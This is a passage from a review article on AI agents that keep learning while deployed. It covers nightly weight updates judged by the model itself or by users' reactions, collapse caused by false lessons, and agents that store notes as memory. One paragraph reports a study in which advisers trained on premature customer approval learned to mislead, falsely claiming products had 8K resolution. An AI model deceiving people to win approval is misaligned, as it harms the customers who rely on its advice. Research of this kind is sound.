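| Separate reader | A second model, frozen before the run | The request, the user's words and the user's next move, but never the result |

### Self-judging over time

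When training was judged by the true outcome, the average exam score in the shop rose from 13 to 62 within a week and was 63 on day 14. The self-judging assistant learned almost as fast at first, averaging 55 on day 7, but fell to 27 by day 14. Adding the user's words didn't help, and those runs averaged 45 on day 7 and 23 on day 14. An assistant that never trained scored 14.

Kongsilp let five runs of the assistant that received the user's words continue for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at 15 by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end of the year, with three of them at zero. A single run with the true outcome as judge stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week. The decline also occurred with all four add-on designs Kongsilp tried, including one that froze older add-ons and trained new ones beside them to protect earlier learning. These designs averaged 46 to 53 on day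 7 and 26 to 38 on day 14.

Bad lessons are one likely cause, since 17% to 47% of the lessons in self-judging runs were failures. But among those runs alone, the share of failures was only weakly related to the final score, so something else probably contributed. Each night's training also changed the judge, which may have become worse at spotting failures.

Larger experiments found the same rise and fall. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths problems without showing it the answers. One method rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often over several attempts. At first this worked as well as training with the real answers, but then the model's answers kept getting more consistent while becoming less accurate. The researchers tried five kinds of self-generated reward with many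 settings, and nearly all eventually made the model worse. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 training steps.

He and colleagues explain that such rewards make a model more likely to give whatever answer it already tends to give. If five of eight attempts give 12 when the right answer is 15, training rewards 12, and next time perhaps six of eight will give 12. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, the training changed whether its answer was right on only three. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how errors spread between problems. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training it towards an answer on one problem can push it towards that answer on others, and in extreme cases it ends up giving the same answer to everything.

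Self-judging doesn't always fail, though. Training on 128 problems or fewer caused no collapse in experiments by He and colleagues, while training on 512 or more did. A model also kept improving when it checked its own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Checking an agent's work is often harder. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) reports that its trained models were still usually wrong when they declared a task finished.

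### Polite reactions to failure

A separate, frozen reader avoids one weakness of self-judging because the assistant's training can't change the reader. Kongsilp built three versions of this reader from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Each version read the user's reaction and rated the assistant's attempt as exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong, wrong or unclear. Only attempts rated exactly right or acceptable became lessons.

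Kongsilp tested the first reader with simulated users who reacted plainly, saying "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. The runs averaged 40 on day 14, against 16 for the assistant that judged itself with the user's words. Each run had learned from at most seven lessons, compared with about 250 or more when the true outcome was the judge. The stated verdict, which rules out misreading the user, also produced at most seven lessons per run, yet three of its five runs reached 54 or more, so a few correct lessons were evidently enough to teach the assistant to complete a purchase.

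The next experiment made the users more lifelike. When the assistant bought nothing, about half of them gave up, often warmly. The user who wanted loafers wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second reader, which had trained on about 48,000 reactions labelled by a 32-billion-parameter model, classified this message as the highest praise with 92% confidence. In three of the five runs with this reader, the assistant trained on one to three such messages on the first night. Its exam scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next morning and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57.

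The training procedure made these mistakes more harmful. It treated each step of an attempt as a separate example. An attempt without a purchase took all 15 steps, while a successful one took three or four, so one failed attempt could outweigh four successful ones. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, counting every lesson once and training only after five new lessons had come in, but two of the five runs still collapsed.

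The third reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It did not count sarcasm, silence, grudging acceptance or thanks for the effort as clear verdicts, so the assistant learned nothing from them. On recorded reactions, this reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar rule for replies to coding assistants, which treats ambiguous replies as neutral and separately records whether the user's verdict was fair.

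This test of the third reader wasn't fully independent, because Kongsilp built that reader after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers message. A bigger model might not solve the problem either. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data misread about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, even though it had written them itself.

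With the third reader as judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached when the true outcome was used instead. On its first night, the fifth run learned from one attempt in which the assistant politely gave up, and its score fell to zero.

### How one bad lesson can end a run

A rough calculation shows that even a good reader can give the assistant false lessons. On the first day, about 24 of the 30 attempts end without a purchase, and in about 12 of those the user gives up. If the reader misreads 15.8% of those 12, the assistant gets about two false lessons that night. If it misreads 1.0%, about one run in nine gets a false lesson on the first night, and the chance that at least one of five runs does is about 45%.

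The precision formula shows what happens afterwards. Since about half of the failures end in a give-up and the second reader misread about 16% of those, it accepted roughly 8% of failures. Suppose it also accepted 40% of successes, which is a guess. With 30 attempts a day, the expected lessons are:

| Assistant's success rate | Good lessons per day | Bad lessons per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
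| 15% (at the start) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 47% |
| 60% (after a good first week) | 7.2 | 1.0 | 88% |
| 1% (after a collapse) | 0.1 | 2.4 | 5% |

With the same judge, an assistant that starts well soon produces mostly good lessons, while one that has collapsed gets roughly one good lesson every eight days, with about 20 bad ones in between. In the three collapsed runs, 96% to 100% of lessons were failures.

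This feedback makes the correlation of −0.81 between failed lessons and final scores partly circular. Among the 97 two-week runs, those judged by the true outcome therefore had no failed lessons, and all ended at 60 to 63. Ten runs with a separate reader had under 10% failed lessons and ended at 34 to 60. Nine others had 45% or more, and six of those ended at 3 or below.

The first night gives the study's best evidence that bad lessons cause collapses, because every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

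Mathematical work on noisy judges suggests that occasional errors needn't be this destructive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common form of reinforcement learning in which the judge accepts a share t of successes and a share f of failures. Their result depends on the sign of

J = t − f

If J is positive, errors slow learning but the model still improves. If J is negative, failures come to dominate. The researchers saw this change when J was near zero, in a test that trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also found that failures did not multiply when the judge was a set of software tests that let some wrong programs through.

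In the example above J is 0.32, so the theory predicts improvement. Simple imitation should help too, because 47% of the lessons are sound and the assistant succeeds only 15% of the time. But both predictions are averages over many lessons. In these runs, an assistant with one user got at most six lessons on its first night, so one or two bad lessons could make up most of its training. A company that combines thousands of users' reactions in each update is much less exposed to such bad luck, but just as exposed to a judge that is wrong more often than right.

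### Clean lessons that were too scarce

Kongsilp extended the runs with the third reader to 60 days. The four that had done well scored 53 to 60 on day 14, 36 to 44 on day 30, and 9 to 22 on day 60. By then, the average score of these four and the collapsed run was no better than the self-judging assistant's. With the true outcome as judge, the assistant still scored 62 on day 60.

Only 2% to 10% of the lessons in these four runs were failed attempts, but there were few lessons of any kind. The reader accepted only attempts that received clear approval, which was rare, so the assistant learned from about one in eight or nine of its good attempts. It got about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome determined which attempts became lessons.

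The study doesn't establish why the runs faded, but repetition is a plausible cause. The store of recent examples held 40 to 50 lessons, so at two a day each lesson stayed in the nightly training for about three weeks, compared with about two days when the true outcome was the judge. The assistant may have overfitted to a few old purchases made by earlier versions of itself. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the fade, because runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains. But those runs stopped on day 14, before the fade began in the longer ones. The remaining bad lessons may also have contributed, since 2% to 10% of the roughly 120 lessons, or 2 to 12, were failures. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would separate these explanations.

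### Customers who cannot see the result

The simulated shoppers knew whether they had got what they asked for, but customers in τ²-bench see only the conversation, so they can't tell whether the agent changed the right booking. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights, then thanked it and left, although the agent had not completed the task. The third reader was 99% confident that the customer fully approved. It was right about the customer's opinion, but the customer wrongly believed the task was done.

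In the 30-day runs, 80% of the lessons this reader accepted were failures. The agent practised only on airline and retail tasks, but the exam also covered telecom. The table gives the share of exam tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter agent completed on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
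| Third reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |

The smaller agent survived with its airline and retail scores unchanged, probably because it learned from only about two conversations a day.

The reader approved 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones, so J was −0.24. At that value, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts decline no matter how many lessons there are. The theory is about reinforcement learning, but the precision formula gives the same threshold for imitation. J was +0.44 on retail tasks, yet performance on them didn't improve either. The same add-on learned from both kinds of task, so bad airline lessons may have undermined the retail ones. The drop in retail performance was also small enough to be due to chance.

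*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found the same problem with much stronger agents on this benchmark. Three people read 150 conversations and rated how satisfying each one was for the customer. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings did not predict success. On a larger set, a language model rated satisfaction without seeing the agent's actions. Of the conversations it rated as satisfying, 24.1% had failed in retail and 62.1% in airline.

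A judge with better evidence did better. When a language model could read the agent's tool calls and was asked whether the agent had resolved the task and followed the policy, 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, simulated users considered 56% of 800 failed actions done when the agent reported back. This fell to 27% after a check of the website's state. Some of these cases weren't errors, because the user had asked the agent to stop.

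Training on approval given too early can also teach a model to mislead. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping advisers on the reactions of simulated customers. When customers rated the advice before finding out what they had bought, their ratings rose during training, but the advice eventually left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. One model falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it. When customers saw the outcome before rating, both their satisfaction and their real benefit improved. A travel assistant could ask for a rating after the customer has received the new booking, but it would get fewer and later answers, so it would have even less to learn from.

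### Correct lessons from too few kinds of task

In τ²-bench, even using the true outcome as the judge produced a worse agent overall. All the lessons were correct, but with the larger model 72% of them came from airline tasks. The benchmark has more than twice as many retail tasks to practise. Airline scores rose, while telecom scores fell in all six runs with this judge, across both model sizes.

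Learning only from successes favours whatever a system already does well. Suppose the agent serves 10 airline and 20 retail customers a day. At its starting success rates of 28% and 11%, it gets 2.8 airline and 2.2 retail successes to learn from, so 56% come from airline. At the final rates of 35% and 6%, it gets 3.5 and 1.2, and airline's share is 74%. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports a similar shift in models that work with images and text. The original data was balanced across five difficulty levels, but in the data these models generated for their own training, the easiest level made up 51.1% of examples and the hardest almost disappeared. The imbalance grew with more rounds of self-improvement.

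Replaying equal numbers of lessons from each kind of task might help, but Kongsilp did not test this. Replay could not directly protect performance on telecom tasks, because there were no telecom lessons to replay. The evidence for narrowing is weak. Each condition had only three runs, one airline task changes the score by five percentage points, and there was no untrained run for comparison.

### How far the results carry over

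The study has one author, whose company funded it, though the data and code are public. The judges are simplified versions of published methods, so the originals might do better. The comparison with the true outcome is also imperfect because, in the shop, only the other judges gave the assistant a second try after a rejected attempt. Training then taught the assistant to prefer a successful retry to the original failure, and this extra training could explain some of the decline under self-judging. Larger models may also judge themselves better. Learning to press "Buy Now" is a simple skill compared with most office work.

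The simulated users are a more serious limit, because Kongsilp chose how often they would give up politely. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the predecessor of τ²-bench and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, objected less to mistakes and gave better ratings. Real customers may therefore thank an agent for failed work less often, though they don't always show their dissatisfaction. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, studied ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, which were 17.8% of the cases. The best method for detecting this dissatisfaction from what users wrote next reached an average precision of about 33%, compared with 17.8% for guessing.

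Two studies with real people had better results. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021), a system wrote instructions and learned from how people carried them out. Over 14 rounds, task completion rose from 44.8% to 79.4%. The original version still scored 45.1% when the researchers retested it in the last round, so users getting better at the task doesn't explain the gain. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) also reports improvement over a long deployment, using the feedback implied by people's replies. Each system did only one narrow task, so neither study could show the narrowing that Kongsilp saw. The first study supports Kongsilp's suggestion to learn from what users do, because the lack of a purchase can reveal a failure that a polite reply hides.

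*Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison with larger models. It trained models of 4 to 30 billion parameters overnight. A stronger model corrects the day's attempts, without relying on users' reactions, and software replays the corrected versions in simulated services to check that they work. A second stage repairs single steps and lets the assistant finish the task itself. Failed attempts can become correct training examples, which deals with both false approval and scarcity. After three nights, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.8 out of 100, against 21.8 for the best alternative, and it still did well on tasks from the first day.

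These gains may not last, since the runs with Kongsilp's third reader also looked healthy for two weeks. The tests used one invented user, and a real assistant can't reset an airline's database to try a booking again. Reliable checks don't guarantee steady progress either. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), four separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model taught themselves over three rounds, using tasks whose answers software could check. Only one copy improved in every round.

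## Agents that learn by writing notes

Kongsilp's assistant stored its lessons in weights that affected everything it did, so one bad nightly update could ruin it. An agent with an external memory can instead write a short rule after each task and look it up when a similar task arrives. The rule can then help, or do harm if it is mistaken, only when the agent finds it and follows it.

### From a finished task to a stored rule

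*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025. A few well-known systems developed the idea of learning from stored experience. Reflexion (2023) had a model comment on its own failed attempt and read the comment before trying again. Voyager (2023), which played Minecraft, saved working programs as skills it could reuse. ReasoningBank (2025) used a language model to judge which attempts had succeeded and which had failed, and drew general strategies from both.

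Many companies already let agents search a fixed set of documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A bank's assistant can look up the fee for a foreign withdrawal this way, but serving customers doesn't change the documents. An agent that writes notes adds to the material it can search as it works, and it can record things the original documents leave out, such as which of two similar procedures worked.

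### A bank's customers, served four times

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether notes add anything to document search. It used the banking tasks of τ-bench, which work like those of τ²-bench except that the agent has to discover the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. Leading models had solved about 25% of these tasks on a single try, and only about 40% even with the crucial documents already in the prompt.

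The agent tried each of 97 tasks four times, finishing a full round of tasks before starting the next. There were three versions:

- The control searched the policy documents and remembered nothing between tries.
- The verdict version found out after each task whether the result was right or wrong. After a success it saved the decisive action as a rule. After a failure it could save only a warning against what it had done, since it did not know the right answer.
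- The correction version also received the full list of correct actions after each failure, and turned that into a rule.

Each rule had a "WHEN … THEN …" form, such as this invented example, "WHEN a customer wants the highest cash back but refuses an annual fee, THEN apply for the Silver card." In the correction version, software rejected any rule that left out a crucial detail, such as the name of the card. The agent could save notes only after the conversation ended and the feedback arrived, so it did not save a confident mistake made halfway through.

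| Model and version | Success per try | Tasks solved at least once | Solved again on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, control | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, control | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 83% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the control's, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Of the 84 tasks the control never solved, the agent solved 22 at least once with corrections and only 5 with verdicts, which makes sense because a warning rules out one wrong action and leaves many others. With corrections, the agent improved between rounds, solving 9 tasks in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23, while the control's count stayed flat.

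The 88% in the last column rests on few cases. In the published task-by-task results, the verdict version retried a task after a success 26 times and succeeded again 23 times. Even the control repeated 61% of its successes, because some tasks are easy for the model every time. The correction version repeated 65%, barely more than the control.

All three Mistral versions solved 3.1% of tasks on all four tries, the strict measure of reliability. On that measure, an agent that fails a task, learns from it and then succeeds three times in a row gets no credit. In the last three tries alone, the control solved 3 tasks every time, the verdict version 7 and the correction version 10. Notes did make the agent more dependable, although only on a small share of the tasks.

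### When one model reads another's notes

Tablan and colleagues then froze the two stores built from corrections and let each model read the other's. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31.4% of tasks with Mistral's notes, up from 24.8%. Mistral Large solved 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, up from 6.4%, compared with 17.0% with its own. Part of the difference between 28.9% and 17.0% arises because Mistral's own store started empty. By the fourth round, Mistral was solving 24% of tasks with its own notes.

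Mistral also gained more than Sonnet because it had more to learn. Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral had solved only 7 that Sonnet never did alone. Each reader succeeded in just under a third of its tries on those tasks.

In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), four other models read notes that GPT-6 Astra had written while controlling a robot, and all four got better at placing utensils in a holder. This suggests that a company could keep its notes when it changes models, unlike a LoRA add-on, which works only with the network it was trained for.

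### Learning or an answer key

The agent in the banking study faced the same 97 tasks in every round, so its notes could simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues argue that the notes were more than stored answers, because the simulated customer phrased things differently each time, the agent had to recognise the situation, and the notes helped a different model. The first two points are fair, but the third is weak because stored answers would also help a different model.

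Their results include a small test of whether lessons transfer between tasks. Towards the end of the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, so if those lessons helped with new tasks, the first round should have beaten the control. Mistral Large solved 5 tasks in that round with verdicts and 9 with corrections, against 6 for the control. Sonnet solved 26 against 22. These differences are small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that each task depends on its own decisive rule, which is plausible, but it means the gains came almost entirely from repeating the same tasks.

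Customers bring the same problems repeatedly, so an agent that handles the second case better than the first is still useful.

*SENTINEL* (2026), a paper about training agents, raises a further problem with the corrections. Its audit of the same 97 tasks found some that a correct agent could fail because of details that no document mentions. For example, a tool for closing accounts has an optional field for the reason. In eight tasks, the official answer leaves this field blank, so an agent that enters any reason fails. Mistral solved none of these eight tasks without notes, but solved five at least once with Sonnet's notes. Because a list of correct actions reveals such details, Mistral may have learned the grader's quirks there rather than anything about banking. Only 2 of the 22 tasks that Mistral newly solved with its own notes are among the eight, so the main result doesn't depend on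 them.

The feedback was also always right, whereas real verdicts are often wrong, which matters a great deal when few tries succeed. The verdict version succeeded on about 10% of tries. With the "reasonably good judge" from the earlier arithmetic, which accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, two thirds of the tries it saved as successes would have been failures. The agent had instructions never to contradict a rule marked as verified, so it would probably have kept obeying the false ones.

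All three researchers work for The Memory Company, whose product, Spark, stored the notes. They released their data and code, so others can check the figures, but they ran each version only once.

### Notes tested on new tasks

A fairer test would build notes on some tasks and try them on others, with several runs and without perfect feedback. The two groups should not depend on the same few documents, or the notes could still contain answers to the test tasks. SENTINEL splits the banking tasks this way for training weights, with 57 for training and 40 for testing, and the same split would suit an experiment with notes.

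Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, come close to this with the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. They built notes on half the tasks in each domain, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves, and repeated the whole procedure three times. The note-writers were not told which attempts had actually succeeded. In their own method, two different models each attempt a task twice, and a third compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. A lesson is stored only if the first two models both approve it. The table shows average success over the three domains.

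| Source of the notes | Same tasks again | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| One model reflecting on one attempt | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| One model comparing four attempts | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Several models, with a vote on each lesson | 86.6% | 85.1% |

Most of the gain survived on new tasks, which is much better evidence of learning than the banking study offers. But the simplest method, in which an agent thinks over what it just did and writes down a lesson, produced no gain on those tasks. The improvement seems to come from comparing attempts and checking lessons.

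The agent's improvement can't come entirely from knowledge borrowed from the other models. On repeated retail tasks, it scored 82.2% without notes, 86.6% with notes when its own model filled every role, and 88.6% with notes when a mix of models did. The new tasks fell under the same company policies as the old ones, so the experiment shows transfer within a job but doesn't test transfer from one job to another.

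Other tests of this kind have mostly had similar results. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents with memories from 100 training tasks solved 47 to 49 of 50 new tasks, while an agent with no memory solved 39.

### Whether writing a summary helps

Instead of writing notes, an agent can keep the full records of its earlier attempts. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four settings, such as one code repository and one database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Adding records of past successes to the agent's input raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Reinforcement learning on the weights alone raised it to 37.0%, and the best combination of the two methods raised it to 51.6%. So experience can help an agent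 with new tasks in a familiar setting without first being turned into rules.

In comparisons, agents often do better with the raw record than with notes. Asawa and colleagues measured each system's improvement over its own performance without memory, as a share of the possible improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25.4% with its full history and 18.2% with a notepad that it updated itself. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 20.1% and 7.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad.

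Whether notes work better than retrieving past records seems to depend on the task. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) found that short written strategies could beat retrieval of similar past records on web tasks, where the records are long and cluttered. On tasks that required precise use of software tools, several note-writing methods did worse than retrieval, perhaps because a summary drops exact details the tools need. In a separate test on remembering conversations, three memory systems all improved when they could search the original records alongside the notes, with one system's score rising from 73.6% to 82.8%. Notes take less computation to read than a long history, and a history eventually outgrows the model's input, so a sensible system would write notes but keep the original records.

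### Anthropic's memory and dreaming

Anthropic sells this kind of learning as part of Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents that it launched in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the notes are ordinary files that the agent reads and edits with the same tools it uses for other work. Several agents can share a store, and a company can make its shared notes read-only while letting agents write to a separate store for each user. A log records which agent and session made each change. Developers can restore an earlier version or remove content from the history.

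In May the company added a feature it calls dreaming. An agent working on one task can't see when other agents make the same mistake, so a scheduled process reviews many sessions together and looks for recurring errors, methods that agents converge on and shared team preferences. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that the process reads an existing store of notes and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and builds a new store, leaving the old one intact. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

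This arrangement is much better for catching errors than nightly changes to a model's weights, if somebody does the reviewing. But it has no built-in way to judge whether a session succeeded. The same release includes a separate grader that checks an agent's work against written criteria, but nothing in the announcement indicates that dreaming uses the grader's results to select lessons.

The reported gains all come from customers, in Anthropic's own announcements. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reports 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory, at 27% lower cost. Wisedocs, which processes documents, reports 30% faster verification. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests of dreaming. None of them gives a starting rate or describes a comparison group. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so Harvey's agents must have finished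 at most about 17% of their tasks before. The agents' notes included workarounds for particular file types. If a problem with one file type was blocking most tasks, a single good note could produce a rise of that size. Such a rise would be weak evidence that notes help with jobs agents already do fairly well.

### Finding, following and correcting a note

Much of what agents store does not affect what they do. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 runs on 500 programming tasks, with three memory systems in four configurations. Success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those of an agent without memory. A language model checked each run and judged that most of the notes the agent received were irrelevant, and the agent left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. If an agent receives a relevant note in 30 out of 100 tasks and acts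 on it in a third of those, the note could matter in only 10 tasks, some of which the agent would have solved anyway.

Relying on past experience can also make an agent check its work less. On the database tasks, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that the agent with past attempts in its input increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to test them. It submitted more correct answers than before, but also more wrong ones. Adding reinforcement learning largely restored the checking.

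Notes may hurt strong models the most. In *REM* (2026), the same notes about a body of code helped three weaker models slightly and hurt the two strongest, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 47.5% to 39.4%. Each model ran only once, but the paper reasonably suggests that a note that points a weaker model in the right direction can distract one that would have found the fault unaided. In *XferAgent* (2026), one model also did worse on a set of general questions with each of the rival memory methods than with no memory. Sonnet, the stronger model in the banking study, still gained from notes, probably because ability can't replace knowledge of a bank's own rules. Notes seem most useful for facts that the agent has no other way to work out.

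People can repair a wrong note. Zhu and colleagues took retail cases in which the agent's search returned a note known to be false, and ran each case three ways. The agent succeeded 40% of the time with the note left in, 55% with it deleted and 65% with it corrected. But someone has to find the wrong note first, and nothing in a note shows that it has gone out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with valid experience of earlier tasks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. With out-of-date experience, their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

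## How an agent's notes can repeat its errors

Deleting a wrong note doesn't always get rid of the error, because the agent may write the same note again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a mistake can last. An agent reuses an error when it keeps finding a faulty rule in its notes and following it, and deleting the rule stops this. An agent reproduces an error when the faulty rule shapes its new attempts and it writes the rule again when summarizing them. NELL's mistake about Internet cookies spread in a similar way, through patterns the program learned from its own false beliefs.

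### A rule that comes back

An agent's notes could repeat its errors even if every verdict on success is correct. In an invented example, an agent plays a text game in which it must find a mug and heat it within a limited number of steps. The mug is on the countertop in 7 kitchens out of 10 and in a cabinet in the other 3. In its first kitchen, the agent finds the mug in a cabinet, completes the task and writes the rule "Mugs are in the cabinets," which was true of that kitchen.

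1. In the next ten kitchens, the agent follows the rule and opens every cabinet, which uses up its steps. It succeeds in the three kitchens where the mug is in a cabinet. All four of its successes now support the rule, so its summary says, "Always search the cabinets for mugs."
2. Ten more kitchens give three more successes, again all with the mug in a cabinet. The agent rewrites the rule as "Mugs are reliably in the cabinets," with seven successes behind it.
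3. A developer deletes every version of the rule but keeps the records. The agent summarises its seven successes, writes the rule again, and completes three of the next ten tasks. An agent that started with the countertop would have completed seven.

Every lesson here comes from a real success, so lesson precision is 100% and a better judge wouldn't help. The error persists because the records contain no attempt that began at the countertop, much as Cursor gets no reactions to edits that Tab never suggests. The agent could fix this by occasionally ignoring the rule, or by studying its failures, which all ended with a fruitless search of the cabinets.

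### Keeping records or keeping rules

Wang and colleagues tested agents in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop, the simulated shop that Kongsilp also used. They ran three open models through ten rounds. In each round, the agent practised on 50 tasks and updated its store, then the researchers tested it on 60 to 134 other tasks with the store frozen. All the memory designs got the same practice tasks, and the researchers repeated everything three times. The averages below cover all nine combinations of model and environment.

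| What the agent keeps | Success on exam tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Inferred rules | 49.0% |
| Raw records and inferred rules | 49.3% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with temporary advice for each task | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates its results, since on average every kind of memory was better than none. But adding rules to the raw records lowered scores by 4.2 points. The worst case was Llama-4-Scout in ScienceWorld, where its score fell from 20.0% with records alone to 7.2% with both, below its 9.4% with no memory.

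The last row of the table is the proposed remedy, which the researchers call Anti-Persistence. The agent permanently stores only what it did and whether it worked. For a new task, software retrieves similar records and either passes them on unchanged or has the model turn them into advice: actions to copy, a general plan, or warnings drawn from failures. It chooses among these options mainly by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards any advice after the task. Although the agent sometimes writes new advice, it needed about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 to 10.2 for the other three memory designs, partly because it often used the records directly.

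That comparison changes several things at once. In a more direct test, agents could use the advice in both conditions, and the conditions differed only in whether agents kept it for later tasks.

| Model and environment | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
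| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that stored rules can do harm, especially with a weaker model. It doesn't show how much of the harm comes from reproduction, because some could come from agents reusing the old advice.

The evidence for reproduction itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues marked a rule as suspect if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of six settings, rules written from attempts guided by a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Reproduction would cause this pattern, but so would difficult tasks, because they lower the success rate of every rule that agents retrieve for them. The researchers say they have not shown a causal effect. Researchers could test for one by planting a false rule, deleting it after a few rounds, and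 comparing how often it returned when they kept the records of attempts it had guided and when they removed them.

Anti-Persistence doesn't fully prevent repeated errors either. In the mug example, temporary advice based on the agent's successes would recommend the cabinets every time. The option to draw warnings from failures might prevent this, which is a good reason to store failed attempts too.

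### Notes that help on one task and harm the next

"Mugs are in the cabinets" is an over-general note, one that leaves out a condition it depends on. Checking such a note on similar tasks may not reveal the missing condition, because those tasks may happen to satisfy it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, published a way to look for the failures before storing the note. The agent has to say when a note applies, what to do and what should happen as a result. Software then tries the note on three groups of tasks:

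- 8 tasks on which it should help
- 16 tasks chosen to refute it, such as requests that look similar but need a different action
- 16 tasks that the agent already solves

By default, the agent stores the note only if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5% of the second, and lowers the score on the third by no more than 1 point.

In one run, the agent proposed 380 notes and stored 104. The tests rejected 101 others that had helped enough on tasks like the original one. Attempts to refute those 101 succeeded 22.8% of the time, against 1.3% for the stored notes. A developer who checked only whether notes helped on similar tasks would have thought the 101 rejected notes, more than a quarter of all the candidates, were useful.

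Some notes needed only narrower wording. Under one candidate rule, the agent edited the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule raised scores on similar tasks by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 refutation tests. It also applied when a user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder. The system restricted it to cases where exactly one event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. The narrower rule raised scores by 7.6 points and failed none of the tests.

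With Tang and colleagues' complete procedure, 3.6% of stored notes later caused harm on other tasks, compared with 10.6% without the refutation tests. Replacing the software checks with a language model's opinion gave 9.4%, so most of the protection depended on a reliable check. Sixteen tests will also miss many rare failures. A note that does harm in one out of ten nearby cases has about a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of passing all 16.

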